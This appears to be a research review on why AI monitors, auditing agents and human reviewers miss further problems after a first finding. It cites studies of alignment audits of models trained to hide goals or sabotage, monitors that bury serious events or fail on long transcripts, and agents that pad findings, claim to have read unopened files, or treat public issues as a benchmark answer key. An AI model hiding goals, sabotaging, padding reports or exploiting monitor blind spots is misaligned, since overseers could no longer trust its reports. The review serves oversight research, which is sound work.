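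He and colleagues avoid that limit by breaking successful attacks into recurring components and rewarding successes that the components found so far can't explain. After three target models were trained on the resulting attacks, persistent, adaptive attacks against them succeeded at most 10% of the time on one benchmark. The researchers had also changed how they trained the targets, so this result can't be attributed to the variety of the attacks alone. Novelty rewards also have drawbacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), one raised success on unfamiliar tasks but slightly lowered it on familiar ones, and training collapsed with some other settings.

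This narrowing resembles a subsequent search miss because success with one attack makes the attacker less likely to find another. To show that it is one, researchers would need a matched test that trains the same attacker against targets with and without the first weakness. Restarting the agent in the shop's audit clears its context window, but a trained attacker's habits persist in every new run.

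### Early hypotheses in alignment audits

In an alignment audit, an investigator looks for hidden flaws in a model's behaviour, such as a secret goal. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an agent that attempted a challenge first given to four teams of people. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the target model had learned to exploit systematic biases in the models that score answers during training, and to conceal this. The agent identified the hidden goal in 13% of runs, and Anthropic reports that it "struggles with fixating on early hypotheses". Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

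The improvement fits the diagnosis, because agents that fixate on different hypotheses will together test more hypotheses than one agent would. But it doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because four independent attempts with a 13% chance of success each would include at least one success 43% of the time, whatever caused the failures.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times and ended each run with ten guesses. In one condition, it could also read summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated tool that had already probed the same model. This is close to giving an agent someone else's first findings. The agent did slightly worse overall with the summaries, succeeding in 30.9% of runs compared with 35.5% without them.

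The summaries had large effects in both directions, which are not visible in the average. With them, the agent recognised models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. For models that withhold information to protect animals, recognition fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Agents that read the summaries probed the target about a third as often, and half of them used those probes to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents without the summaries almost never raised. The summaries seem to have replaced the agent's own exploration rather than used up its token budget, since reading didn't count towards that budget. Many of the leads were irrelevant, so the result shows that poor leads can displace an agent's own search. A genuine first finding might have a different effect.

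Xiao and Yu tested the effect of one wrong lead by adding a line to the question in which the user suggested an incorrect answer and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because their searches found less of the evidence against the suggestion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Part of the effect may come from the search tool, which matched keywords, so a query that repeated the suggested name would return documents containing that name. An agent that searches a repository with words from its first finding faces the same problem.

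Finding contrary evidence does not always help. In 45% of the trials in which MiniMax M2.5 opened a document contradicting the suggested answer, it still gave that answer. When Xiao and Yu told the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, MiniMax opened such documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate, while Qwen3-Next gained 23 points. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that judge other agents' work. A false note from a supposed authority reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts. Some judges stopped at the first sign that the note was right, but others checked, reached the correct conclusion and still deferred to the note.

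None of these experiments can show whether finding one real flaw keeps an agent from finding another, because each had only one right answer. A proper test needs a target with unrelated flaws. The target in Anthropic's challenge had many odd behaviours, and in a transcript Anthropic published of a winning run, the agent reported several categories of them and proposed testing how they interact. But the behaviours shared a cause, so finding one would help an agent find the rest.

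*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind audit at Anthropic of five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage the company's work. All five also misbehaved in milder, erratic ways. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 conversations, and its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage. But its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, while a person who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all three. The auditor had found the serious problem but obscured it among lesser ones when it summarized results across conversations, so a longer search would not have helped. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated audit would have succeeded by itself if the models without sabotage training had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models,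 but they did not run that comparison as a matched test.

An early hypothesis can also be wrong. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of having language models look for patterns in another model's behaviour, including one based on the AuditBench work. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. The paper's own method, DISCO, tests each hypothesis in batches. It converts each batch's *p*-value into a multiplier, *κp*^(*κ*−1), and uses the running product of these multipliers to measure the evidence for the hypothesis. With *κ* = 0.5, a batch with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, and one with *p* = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. When the product passes a fixed threshold, or the hypothesis has used its allotted rounds, DISCO allows no more queries about it.

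Madras and colleagues introduced freezing to make their statistical guarantee hold, but it also limits how much of its budget an agent can use to prove its first finding. Three batches at *p* = 0.01 would be enough to reach a threshold of 100. DISCO made more true discoveries than other methods with the same guarantee, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing. Freezing also does not determine what the agent investigates next, so the agent could still use the saved budget to test close variants of its first hypothesis.

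## Monitors, and the people who read their alerts

An auditor's report can list several findings, but a monitor usually returns one result for a whole transcript (the record of what another agent did). That result is a yes-or-no flag or a score for how suspicious the transcript looks, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. It can be correct even if it leaves out the worst thing the agent did.

### One flag for two events

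Suppose the shop has an agent tidy its order database overnight. At step 12, the agent opens a settings file it was told to leave alone, but changes nothing. At step 80, it deletes 4,000 customer orders. In the morning, a monitor reads the transcript and flags it, citing only the restricted file opened at step 12. The flag is correct, and a benchmark that scores one flag per transcript would count it as a success.

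A live monitor could have halted the agent at step 12 and prevented the deletion. After the fact, the missing event changes what the shop does next:

| Decision | Step 12 only | Both events |
|---|---|---|
| Triage: how soon does someone look? | This week | Now |
| Severity rating | Low | High |
| Incident count | 1 | 2 |
| Repair | Restrict access to the file | Also restore the orders and remove the agent's permission to delete |

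A score is more useful than a flag if it reflects the worst event in the transcript. If the breach scores 2 and the deletion scores 9, the transcript scores 9 and goes to the top of the queue. But this only works if the monitor detects the deletion, and the engineer still has to find which step got the 9.

When a monitor raises only one flag per transcript, incident counts come out too low, even if no serious problem is missed. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had experts label every error in 148 agent transcripts. The experts found 841 errors, spread across 144 of the transcripts. A monitor that flagged each of those 144 transcripts once would have raised about one flag for every six errors.

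A monitor may also detect the second event but have no suitable category to report it under. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. A model judged whether, in each conversation, the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its service. The judge could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug, and did so in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or confirming an order. None of the three criteria covered such problems, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under the brand's tone.

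The pass-or-fail check the company relied on reported no failures in the 220 conversations. It used crashes and a few fixed tests, but not the judge's scores. The judge's notes were only suspicions, but in one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, none of which the check had caught. A more capable judge would not have fixed this, because the company's software never acted on what the judge wrote.

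### Several questions in one call

A team that wants a monitor to flag more than one problem can ask it several questions, such as whether the agent opened restricted files, deleted data or misreported its work. The team can ask them all in one call to the model or make a separate call for each. In a single call, the model can see its first answer when it writes the second, so the first may influence the second. In human raters, this is called the halo effect. For example, a teacher who likes an essay's argument may also mark its grammar too generously.

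Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the effect in models that score student essays on five criteria. The measure is how strongly a judge's scores on different criteria correlate after adjusting statistically for essay quality and the judge's harshness. Among six cheaper models, the median correlation was 0.31 when one call covered all five criteria and 0.16 when each criterion had its own call. Five of the six models had a lower correlation with separate calls. Sunkavalli ran this test after the planned analyses and treats it as exploratory. *Multi-Crit* (2025) reports a related result for GPT-4o, which did worse on every measure when it compared responses on all criteria in one pass, even though it was prompted to treat each criterion separately.

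In a monitor, a halo effect would make a subsequent search miss less likely. If a "yes" on restricted files influences the next answer, the monitor becomes more likely to report a deletion, whether or not one took place. The effect could cause missed events in the opposite case, where several clean verdicts in a row make the next "no" more likely.

Reducing halo does not necessarily make verdicts more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three fast, low-priced models both ways on nine sets of texts that people had already judged, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed the two methods to be equally accurate to within 5 points, and 7 were inconclusive. Asking everything at once was better in two and worse in two. Individual verdicts still changed. GPT-5.6 Luna gave a different verdict on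 24% of items when the method changed, about 10 percentage points more than when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the same request.

An earlier study with older models found slightly more benefit from separate calls. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with human essay graders. On one essay question, separate calls improved agreement with the graders in 8 of 10 comparisons, but raised the rank correlation (maximum 1) by at most 0.05.

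With separate calls on short texts, Rao and Callison-Burch's judges needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because most of the expense was in writing the verdicts, which takes a similar amount of text either way. The increase would be larger for a long transcript, since each call would have to read it again. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but only if the new request begins with the same words. Rao and Callison-Burch's software put the criterion before the text, so almost none of this discount applied to the text. A monitoring team could get the discount on a transcript by putting it first and the question last.

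All these judges read essays, answers or replies, and none had to find events in a long record. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, came closer to monitoring. They compared a single judge with a team of six specialised judges on 59 of the *TRAIL* transcripts, which contained 281 labelled errors. One specialist looked for faulty tool calls, for example, and another for departures from the agent's plan. The gap between the two approaches was widest for minor errors:

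| Impact of the error | Single judge | Six specialised judges |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 23–30% | 81% |
| Medium | 41–44% | 97% |
| High | about 75% | 100% |
| All | 54–55% | 95% |

This would happen if a serious error led the single judge to leave out lesser ones. But minor errors may simply be harder to notice, and Jia and colleagues did not test transcripts with the serious errors removed. The specialists also had more chances to catch each error, since it fell within about two specialists' areas on average, and they had instructions and examples tailored to the agent. As scored by an automated grader, the logical consistency judge caught 58% of the errors in its area with generic instructions and 84% with tailored ones. Much of the gain may therefore have come from better instructions rather than from splitting the work.

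The specialists also raised more alarms that matched no labelled error. Only 37% of the plan-quality judge's alarms matched a labelled error, compared with 88% of the tool-call judge's. Some of the unmatched alarms were for real errors that the experts had overlooked.

### Longer transcripts

A monitor can also miss the deletion at step 80 just because the transcript is long, whether or not there was a breach at step 12. In *TRAIL*, models were worse at locating errors in longer transcripts (a correlation of −0.38). Those models are now well out of date, and some transcripts did not fit in their context windows. The longest was 7.5 million tokens, more than seven times the limit of GPT-4.1, one of the models tested.

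Newer monitors differ in how well they handle long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions lengthened from 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict the drop. Average performance across the seven declined smoothly, though no individual monitor's did. A team that tests its monitor only on short transcripts therefore knows little about how it will do on long ones.

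Transcript length can also distort suspicion scores. *Paranoid Monitors*, a workshop paper, artificially lengthened transcripts of an agent making bank transfers. Above 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores on average than malicious ones. An engineer who worked through the queue from the highest score down would tend to reach the malicious transcripts after the harmless ones.

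None of these studies compared transcripts of equal length with and without an earlier breach, so they can't show whether the breach at step 12 would help hide the deletion.

### Does a correct mark hide the unmarked problem?

An alert gives the engineer a first finding before they have started searching. In code review, Spadini and colleagues saw no sign that an earlier reviewer's comment made developers miss other kinds of bug, but their sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Radiologists have worked for decades with a similar tool, computer-aided detection, which is software that marks suspicious spots on a scan for them to accept or reject.

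Adamo and colleagues report that Berbaum and colleagues tested whether such marks reduce subsequent search misses and found no difference between marked and unmarked X-rays. Adamo and colleagues also cite a study by Schartz and colleagues as conflicting evidence. The lack of a difference in the Berbaum study could mean that the marks had no effect, or that they helped readers find marked abnormalities but drew attention away from unmarked ones.

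Later trials show that software helps readers find more overall. In *Computer-aided detection of brain metastasis on 3D MR imaging* (2017), four readers looked for 134 tumours that had spread to the brain, often several in one patient. With the software's marks, they found 81.9% of the tumours, up from 77.6% without them, with no increase in false alarms. Their typical reading time fell from 114 seconds to 72. One reader's median time fell from 148.5 seconds to 47.5, while that reader's detection rate rose slightly.

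The readers may have saved time by searching more efficiently, or by checking the marks and looking less carefully elsewhere. The overall detection rate could rise either way. Suppose a set of scans has 100 tumours and the software marks 80 of them. Without the marks, a reader finds 64 of those 80 and 14 of the other 20, for a total of 78. With the marks, the reader finds 72 of the 80 but only 10 of the other 20, for a total of 82. The total rises by about as much as it did in the trial, but detection of the unmarked tumours falls from 70% to 50%. Ruling this out requires separate detection rates for marked and unmarked tumours, and the metastasis study gives only combined rates.

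In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software* (2022), the software detected 42 of 45 distinct abnormalities on chest X-rays but only 10 of 20 faint ones. Samuel and colleagues found that faint abnormalities were also the ones readers were more likely to miss when another abnormality was present. The software still helped readers, who accepted its mark on 78 of 117 abnormalities they had missed at first. But they had already read the X-rays without it, so the study can't show how they would have searched with the marks visible from the start.

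The U.S. Food and Drug Administration once required that order of reading for digital mammograms, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review. Radiologists had to interpret the mammogram before they saw the software's marks, and they were not to disregard a finding because the software had left it unmarked. A study by Freer and Ulissey, described in the review, shows why both parts of the rule matter. Using the software raised the number of cancers found by 19.5%, but the software had marked only 40 of the 49 cancers found.

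Radiologists in the same study rejected 97.4% of the marks. Engineers whose alerts are mostly false may also get used to dismissing them quickly. If an engineer opens the shop's transcript at step 12, sees that the agent only read a file, and closes the alert, they have judged that event correctly. But the transcript now counts as reviewed, so nobody else is likely to reach step 80.

An experiment could measure this directly by giving every engineer the same transcript with both events. Half would get an alert pointing to step 12, and half would get an alert to review the transcript, with no step identified. If fewer engineers in the first group reported the deletion, the pointer to step 12 would be the cause. None of the radiology trials described here made the equivalent comparison, so it remains unknown whether a correct AI mark makes people miss unmarked problems.

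### Changing what the monitor reports

The simplest change is to keep reading after the first flag. A live monitor can still halt the agent at once, and a second review can then cover everything the agent did before the halt. Some evidence supports telling a monitor to check every step. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct agent runs and measured how much more often a judge flagged the faulty run than its clean original. For faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, the gap was 69 points when the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply. When the judge had to check each step, the gap was 100 points, meaning it flagged every faulty run and no clean ones. But the measure counts flagged runs, so it doesn't show whether the judge would have listed a second fault.

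Monitors could also report events, with the step, type of problem and severity of each, so that people can check whether a flag has the right cause. When Mohammadi's judge had only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs whose faults did not show in the reply. It flagged the clean originals just as often, so these flags were not evidence that it had detected the faults.

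Researchers have tested whether models can report at this level of detail. Jia and colleagues' specialists gave the correct location for 86% of the labelled errors, compared with at most 49% for the single judge. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) is a larger test, with 1,000 transcripts in which every segment is labelled as containing an error or not. Neither study measured whether an engineer given a list of events fixes more problems than one given a single flag. To avoid the coffee brand's mistake, the list also needs a category for every kind of problem that matters, or at least an "other" category that someone reads.

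The third change is to show the reviewer a list of what the monitor did not examine. The software that runs the monitor should produce this list from its own records, because Kawakoya and colleagues found agents claiming to have analysed files they had never opened. The list would include steps that the software cut to fit the context window and questions that the monitor left unanswered. For the shop, it might read "steps 61 to 95 not examined", which would give the engineer a reason to scroll past step 12. This is the least tested of the three changes, and it would not help catch a deletion that the monitor had read and judged harmless.

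## Writing the instruction and the checklist

Changing the instruction is the easiest remedy to try, because it doesn't require new software or a stronger model. The wording can affect how long an agent searches, what it looks for and how sure it must be before it reports something. A change that improves one of these can make another worse.

### One changed sentence

In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) tested how much a single sentence in the instructions changes human search. They asked 84 students to find Ts among Ls on a screen. Some Ts were dark and easy to see, and others were faint. Every display contained one or two Ts. Forty-five students read this in their instructions, while the other 39 read that they would find "0, 1, or 2 targets". Everyone had 15 seconds per display and got no feedback on their answers after a short practice.

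| | Told "0, 1, or 2" | Told "1 or 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Faint T found when alone | 70.3% | 82.6% |
| Dark T found when alone | 91.0% | 94.5% |
| Both Ts found when both were present | 56.2% | 53.1% |
| Time spent searching when a lone faint T was missed | 9.4 s | 13.7 s |
| Displays with a lone faint T that drew a false alarm | 3.2% | 5.8% |

Students who knew that every display had a target kept looking until they found one. When they missed a lone faint T, time had usually run out, and 31 of the 45 never gave up on one before the limit. Only 1 of the 39 students who expected empty displays was that persistent. The gap lasted through all nine blocks because a missed target looks just like an empty display, so these students had no way to discover their mistake.

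The changed sentence did not help anyone find a second target. Both versions allowed for two targets and differed only in whether there might be none. Once students had found a lone T, the two groups gave up at about the same time. If agents behave the same way, telling one that "this code has at least one flaw" might keep it searching until it finds the login flaw, but not until it also finds the refund flaw.

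The result also shows that a better instruction can make subsequent search misses look worse. If finding one T had no effect on finding the other, the group told "0, 1, or 2" should have found both in about 64% of displays (0.910 × 0.703), and the group told "1 or 2" in about 78%. They fell short by 8 and 25 points, respectively. Cox and colleagues point out that the second group's shortfall was larger entirely because it did better on single targets. A team comparing two instructions should therefore look at how often the agent finds both flaws, as well as the size of the shortfall.

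The researchers tested one group after the other instead of assigning students at random, so differences between the students could explain some of the gap in persistence. But the gap is so large that those differences probably don't explain all of it.

### Asking an agent for 25 findings

For agents, the closest thing to a controlled test of instructions is the set of audits by Momeu and Sen. The agents audited git2, which lets Rust programs use a C library for version control. Within each model's audits, the code, tools and budget stayed the same, and what changed was the guidance. The possible pieces were:

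- a scope, which named three classes of defect and excluded all others
- a list of nine hazards, meaning common ways in which such code goes wrong
- evidence rules, which required one root cause per finding and stored proof from running a program
- a target, under which the audit was not finished until it had 25 findings that met the rules.

The agents could read the project's public list of known issues, so Momeu and Sen counted only defects that were not on it. They ran each version three times. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, ran all six versions, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran two:

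| Model and guidance | New defects in each audit | Findings filed in each audit | Findings that met the evidence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 18, 0, 14 | 34, 18, 35 | 31% |
| DeepSeek, scope | 7, 1, 5 | 22, 14, 17 | 40% |
| DeepSeek, hazards | 17, 17, 15 | 32, 38, 41 | 17% |
| DeepSeek, evidence rules | 2, 7, 9 | 14, 24, 27 | 78% |
| DeepSeek, target | 30, 30, 22 | 78, 62, 50 | 35% |
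| DeepSeek, all four | 14, 20, 18 | 33, 53, 47 | 74% |
| Claude, none | 15, 19, 28 | 30, 36, 33 | 51% |
| Claude, all four | 12, 18, 16 | 29, 34, 37 | 81% |

When DeepSeek was given a single piece of guidance, only the target led every audit to find more new defects than any audit without guidance. It worked by making the agent do more. The average audit cost $3.02 with the target and $0.93 without guidance, but the cost per new defect was about the same, at 11 and 9 cents. The target number may not explain the whole improvement, because the same passage also told the agent to find as many defects as possible and not to stop just because it had reviewed the files.

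A target also gives an agent a reason to pad its list. In the audits where DeepSeek was given only the target, it filed 20 findings that repeated a cause it had already reported, and in one audit it split a single cause into ten findings. These were real defects counted more than once, so an instruction that sets a target also has to define what counts as one problem.

Three of the DeepSeek audits stopped within 19 minutes, after finding at most two new defects and spending no more than $0.40 of a $10 budget. All three had mostly restated issues from the public list, and none had the target or the hazards. These may not be subsequent search misses with the known issues as the first finding, because every audit read the public list, including the best ones. DeepSeek also often wrote in its reasoning that it was taking part in a benchmark, and sometimes that the public issues were the answer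 key. If it believed that, it had little reason to search further. In the auditor that Momeu and Sen later built, only unknown defects count towards the target.

Claude found no more with the full guidance than without it. It was already filing at least 30 findings per audit, so it could meet a target of 25 without doing anything extra. Momeu and Sen then ran one audit with a target of at least 60. Claude filed 26 findings, 12 of them new defects, and stopped after 16 minutes. They conclude that Claude stops when it judges the code covered, whatever the target. One audit is weak evidence for that conclusion. Claude was also never given the target without the evidence rules, which seem to have reduced the target's benefit with DeepSeek.

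### When there are too few problems to find

An agent given a target number of problems to find may invent some to reach it, much as GPT-4o padded its list of errors when a prompt suggested how many a passage had.

Momeu and Sen tested for this with aws-lc-rs, a Rust interface to a cryptography library, in which their earlier audits had found little. Each model audited it three times with a target of 25 unknown defects. Every audit produced only one or two findings, and the judging model rated none of them false. All six audits found the same real defect. In every report, the agent stated how far short of the target it had fallen and why it had stopped. The audits took between 67 and 156 minutes, so the agents didn't simply give up.

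This is good evidence that a target doesn't have to lead to invented findings, at least with recent models. But the agents also had the evidence rules, so an unsupported finding would not have counted towards the 25. Nobody tested the target without those rules on code with few defects, where padding would be most likely.

### Naming problems without excluding others

Agents tended to find fewer defects when the scope was narrowed. DeepSeek's three audits with the scope found 7 distinct new defects, compared with 23 for the three audits without guidance. This is probably because the agents stopped reporting most of what the scope left out, while still finding nearly as much of what it named. Counting both new and public defects, the audits found 18, 13 and 23 cases of undefined behaviour (faults such as reading freed memory, after which a program may do anything) without guidance, and 19,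 13 and 16 with the scope. Crashes and memory leaks, which the scope did not cover, fell from 29 across the three audits to none.

However, agents may never report a kind of problem that nobody names. Some Rust functions are safe only if the caller meets certain conditions, which the documentation has to state. No unguided audit found a new case where the documentation left them out. When the scope named this problem, both auditing models looked for it, but they found at most three cases per audit, and the two models that scored the findings disagreed on whether most of them mattered. The contrast was clearer for unnecessary use of Rust's "unsafe" mode, which switches off some of the compiler's checks. No unguided audit reported it. When Momeu and Sen asked Claude to look only for this, it filed 28 findings in 56 minutes, each with a patch that passed the project's tests. The judge rated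 none of the findings false and nine trivial.

An instruction can avoid both problems by naming the kinds of defect an agent tends to overlook while still asking for everything else. None of the audits tested exactly this, because every version that named classes also excluded the rest. The hazard list came closest, since it was presented as a starting point and excluded nothing. It did not improve on the best unguided audit, but its three audits found 17, 17 and 15 new defects, and none stopped early. Momeu and Sen dropped the list from their later prompt because it had not made the agents find more. A team that can run only one audit might still value the steadier results, but three audits are too few to be sure that the list caused them.

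### Report everything, then filter

With the evidence rules, at least 74% of findings met the standard, compared with at most 51% without them. But the rules also led agents to drop real problems. In every audit, the agent listed the suspicions it had decided not to report. With the full guidance, 28 of Claude's 91 unreported suspicions were real defects, compared with 13 of 124 without guidance. Agents had left many of the unreported defects undecided because they had no program to demonstrate them.

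One way around this is to split the work into two stages. The first agent reports every plausible problem without having to prove it, and a second agent or a person tests each report and discards the false ones. If the first stage finds a share *r* of the problems and the filter keeps a share *k* of the real reports, the final recall is *r* × *k*. Suppose a cautious agent working alone finds 50% of the problems. If the first stage finds 70% and the filter keeps 90% of the real reports, the final recall is 63%. If the filter keeps only 70%, recall falls to 49%, slightly below what the cautious agent achieves alone.

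*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt for the first stage of such a method. The agent's only job is to find bugs, and the prompt explains that a later pass will test each finding and reject false positives. The agent should report even speculative bugs if it can give a concrete reason for them, rate its confidence in each, and "not self-censor borderline findings". It should stop if it notices that it is stretching to find bugs or restating one finding in different words, and it may return an empty report for clean code.

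They tested agents on old versions of 20 software projects, using 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months as the answer key. Two models ran with three different setups:

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 5: recall (findings) | GPT-5.6 Luna: recall (findings) |
|---|---|---|
| One session per project, short prompt | 0.6% (86) | 0.9% (65) |
| 740 sessions with a few files each, short prompt | 5.3% (1,656) | 5.8% (1,826) |
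| 740 sessions with a few files each, full prompt | 7.9% (3,472) | 7.6% (2,774) |

Most of the gain came from splitting the projects into small sets of files. The full prompt added another two or three points, but it is impossible to tell how much of that came from the request to report everything, because the prompt also supplied the text of the files, a description of the project and a map of which functions call which.

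The extra findings were less likely to be on the answer key. With the full prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 filed 1,816 more findings but matched only about 64 more of the maintainers' bugs. Most of the other findings were not false, because maintainers had fixed only some of the bugs in their code. Paina and colleagues had a panel of other models try to demonstrate a sample of 100 findings from each of nine models. The panel confirmed 84% of those not on the answer key. A human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings that both could decide.

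The rate of false alarms varied a lot between models. For Claude Sonnet 5 and two others, the panel confirmed 64% to 73% of the sampled findings, compared with 89% to 95% for the rest. If Claude's sample was typical, its 3,472 findings included roughly 900 to 1,250 false ones, which someone has to filter out. Because the panel checked only samples, PROBE doesn't show how many real bugs a complete second stage would have kept.

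A strict filter can discard a lot of real problems. The simplest rule for code is to keep a finding only if a program demonstrates it. Two models scored 50 findings that Momeu and Sen drew at random from their audits, and neither model rated any of them false. Seventeen of the 50 had no program that anyone could run, so this rule would have discarded about a third of the sample. It would be better to send such findings back with a request for a demonstration, or to pass them to a person.

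### Telling an agent that it missed something

Another common method is to show the agent its own review and ask what it missed. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this on 174 proposed code changes, each with a known bug. One version of the agent reviewed each change once. The other, after its first review, was told "Your previous review likely MISSED important bugs" and instructed to keep any issue it was unsure about. A judging model sorted the comments into those that identified the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise.

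| | GPT-5.2, one review | GPT-5.2, asked what it missed | GPT-5-mini, one review | GPT-5-mini, asked what it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found | 27.0% | 32.8% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Useful comments per noise comment | 5.11 | 1.95 | 2.89 | 0.91 |
| Share of comments that were noise | 16% | 34% | 26% | 52% |

Both models found more of the known bugs but also wrote many more noise comments. The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 found 10 more bugs and wrote about 160 more noise comments, or 16 for each extra bug. GPT-5-mini found 16 more bugs and wrote about 550 more noise comments, or 35 for each. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have been unable to reject the premise that there were more issues to find.

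These figures are less precise than they look. The two versions also had different opening prompts, so the request to look again may not explain the whole change. The judge's prompt did not include the code change under review, so it is unclear how the judge could tell whether a comment was wrong. Both models are about a year old. Even so, the comparison with the aws-lc-rs audits is useful. Those agents received a target they could not reach, but they could run code, had to supply evidence and could say that they had fallen short, whereas the CR-Bench reviewers had only the text of the change and a prompt that assumed they had failed.

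OpenAI found the same trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe how the software generated several critiques and picked the one with the highest combined score for quality and number of flagged passages. Giving more weight to the number of flagged passages made critiques more complete but also added more invented problems. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones, because they filtered some out.

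### Checklists for people

A checklist is an instruction that names each thing to look for. When radiologists first described satisfaction of search, Tuddenham proposed a related remedy in which readers search each image in a fixed order, such as from left to right. Berbaum and colleagues later tested checklists, in one trial on paper and in another with readers speaking the items aloud.

The 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues is unclear about the result. It states that although checklists can help when there is only one target, "they did affect SSM error rates" (SSM means subsequent search miss). The sentence seems to be missing a "not", because its first half sets up a contrast and the next sentence suggests that the possibility of several targets may change how well checklists work. The most likely reading is that neither checklist reduced the error.

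Talking through a search in their own words did seem to help radiologists. When Berbaum and colleagues had them do this, they unexpectedly made fewer subsequent search misses. Adamo and colleagues suggest that speaking made them search more deliberately or adopt a strategy they would not otherwise have used. If the spoken checklist really had no effect, speaking alone can't explain the improvement. The equivalent for an agent is also unclear, since agents usually write out some of their reasoning already.

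In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 developers review a code change that contained a vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it. Also giving them a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the change and its vulnerability, apparently because the developers knew what to look for once they were asked.

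A checklist may matter more when the inspector would not otherwise think of the right answer. In a randomised experiment on medical diagnosis, reported in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, a list of possible diagnoses improved accuracy only when it included the correct one. When the correct diagnosis was missing, accuracy tended to be lower than with no list, though the difference was not statistically significant. A general prompt to write down alternatives did not help. The task was to explain a patient's symptoms rather than to find several abnormalities in one image, but the lesson probably carries over. A line such as "consider other vulnerabilities" resembles the general prompt, while "what happens if two refund requests arrive at once?" resembles a list that includes the correct diagnosis.

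### One call or many

A team can put the whole checklist into one prompt or make a separate call to the model for each item. No published study appears to have compared the two for a code audit. When language models judge short texts, the two methods are usually about equally accurate. But in an audit the agent also has to search the code, and separate calls let it search for each item without the earlier findings in its context window. The agent may have to read the code again in each call, though, so checking ten items separately could cost up to ten times as much.

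Listing several kinds of error in one prompt does not guarantee that an agent will give them equal attention. The prompt in PROBE named eight kinds to look for, including mishandled "unusual but valid inputs", but agents still reported a different mix of bugs from the one maintainers fixed. Missing code for a type of input the software should support made up 18.0% of the maintainers' bugs but 7.7% of the agents' findings. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 9.9% of the maintainers' bugs and 18.5% of the agents' findings. Paina and colleagues did not test the prompt without the list, so the list may have narrowed the gap. The figures suggest that a checklist item is most useful when it covers something the agent tends to leave out.

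### Why a blank item is not a negative finding

If the agent leaves blank the line for simultaneous requests on the shop's checklist, it may have checked the refund code and found nothing, or it may never have looked at the code.

Models often leave items blank even when instructed to answer every one. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, had a model fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings for each chest X-ray. They told it to cover all 12, but it left out at least one on 59% of the lists. They then trained the model three times, rewarding it when a second model could use its list to judge correctly whether a statement about the X-ray was true. One trained version covered nearly all the findings, but another covered an average of only 7.6 of the 12.

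Training can encourage a model to leave blanks if the software treats them as answers. Here, the software replaced every blank with "absent" before the second model saw the list, so the first model was not penalized for leaving out a finding that really was absent.

Models differ in whether they treat a blank on a checklist as a clean result or as missing evidence. Vosoughi and colleagues gave the lists to eight models, which could not see the X-rays, and asked whether the lists supported statements such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs). When the list did not mention the finding and the statement was correct, one model accepted the statement 1% of the time, another accepted it 97% of the time, and the other six fell in between.

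Filling in the blanks automatically makes the models agree, but it also leads them to accept incorrect statements. Once the software had replaced every blank with "absent", seven of the eight models accepted at least 97% of the correct negative statements. They also accepted 90% to 97.5% of the incorrect ones, where the X-ray's original report recorded the finding as present. The readers could not tell which findings had been reported absent and which had simply not been mentioned.

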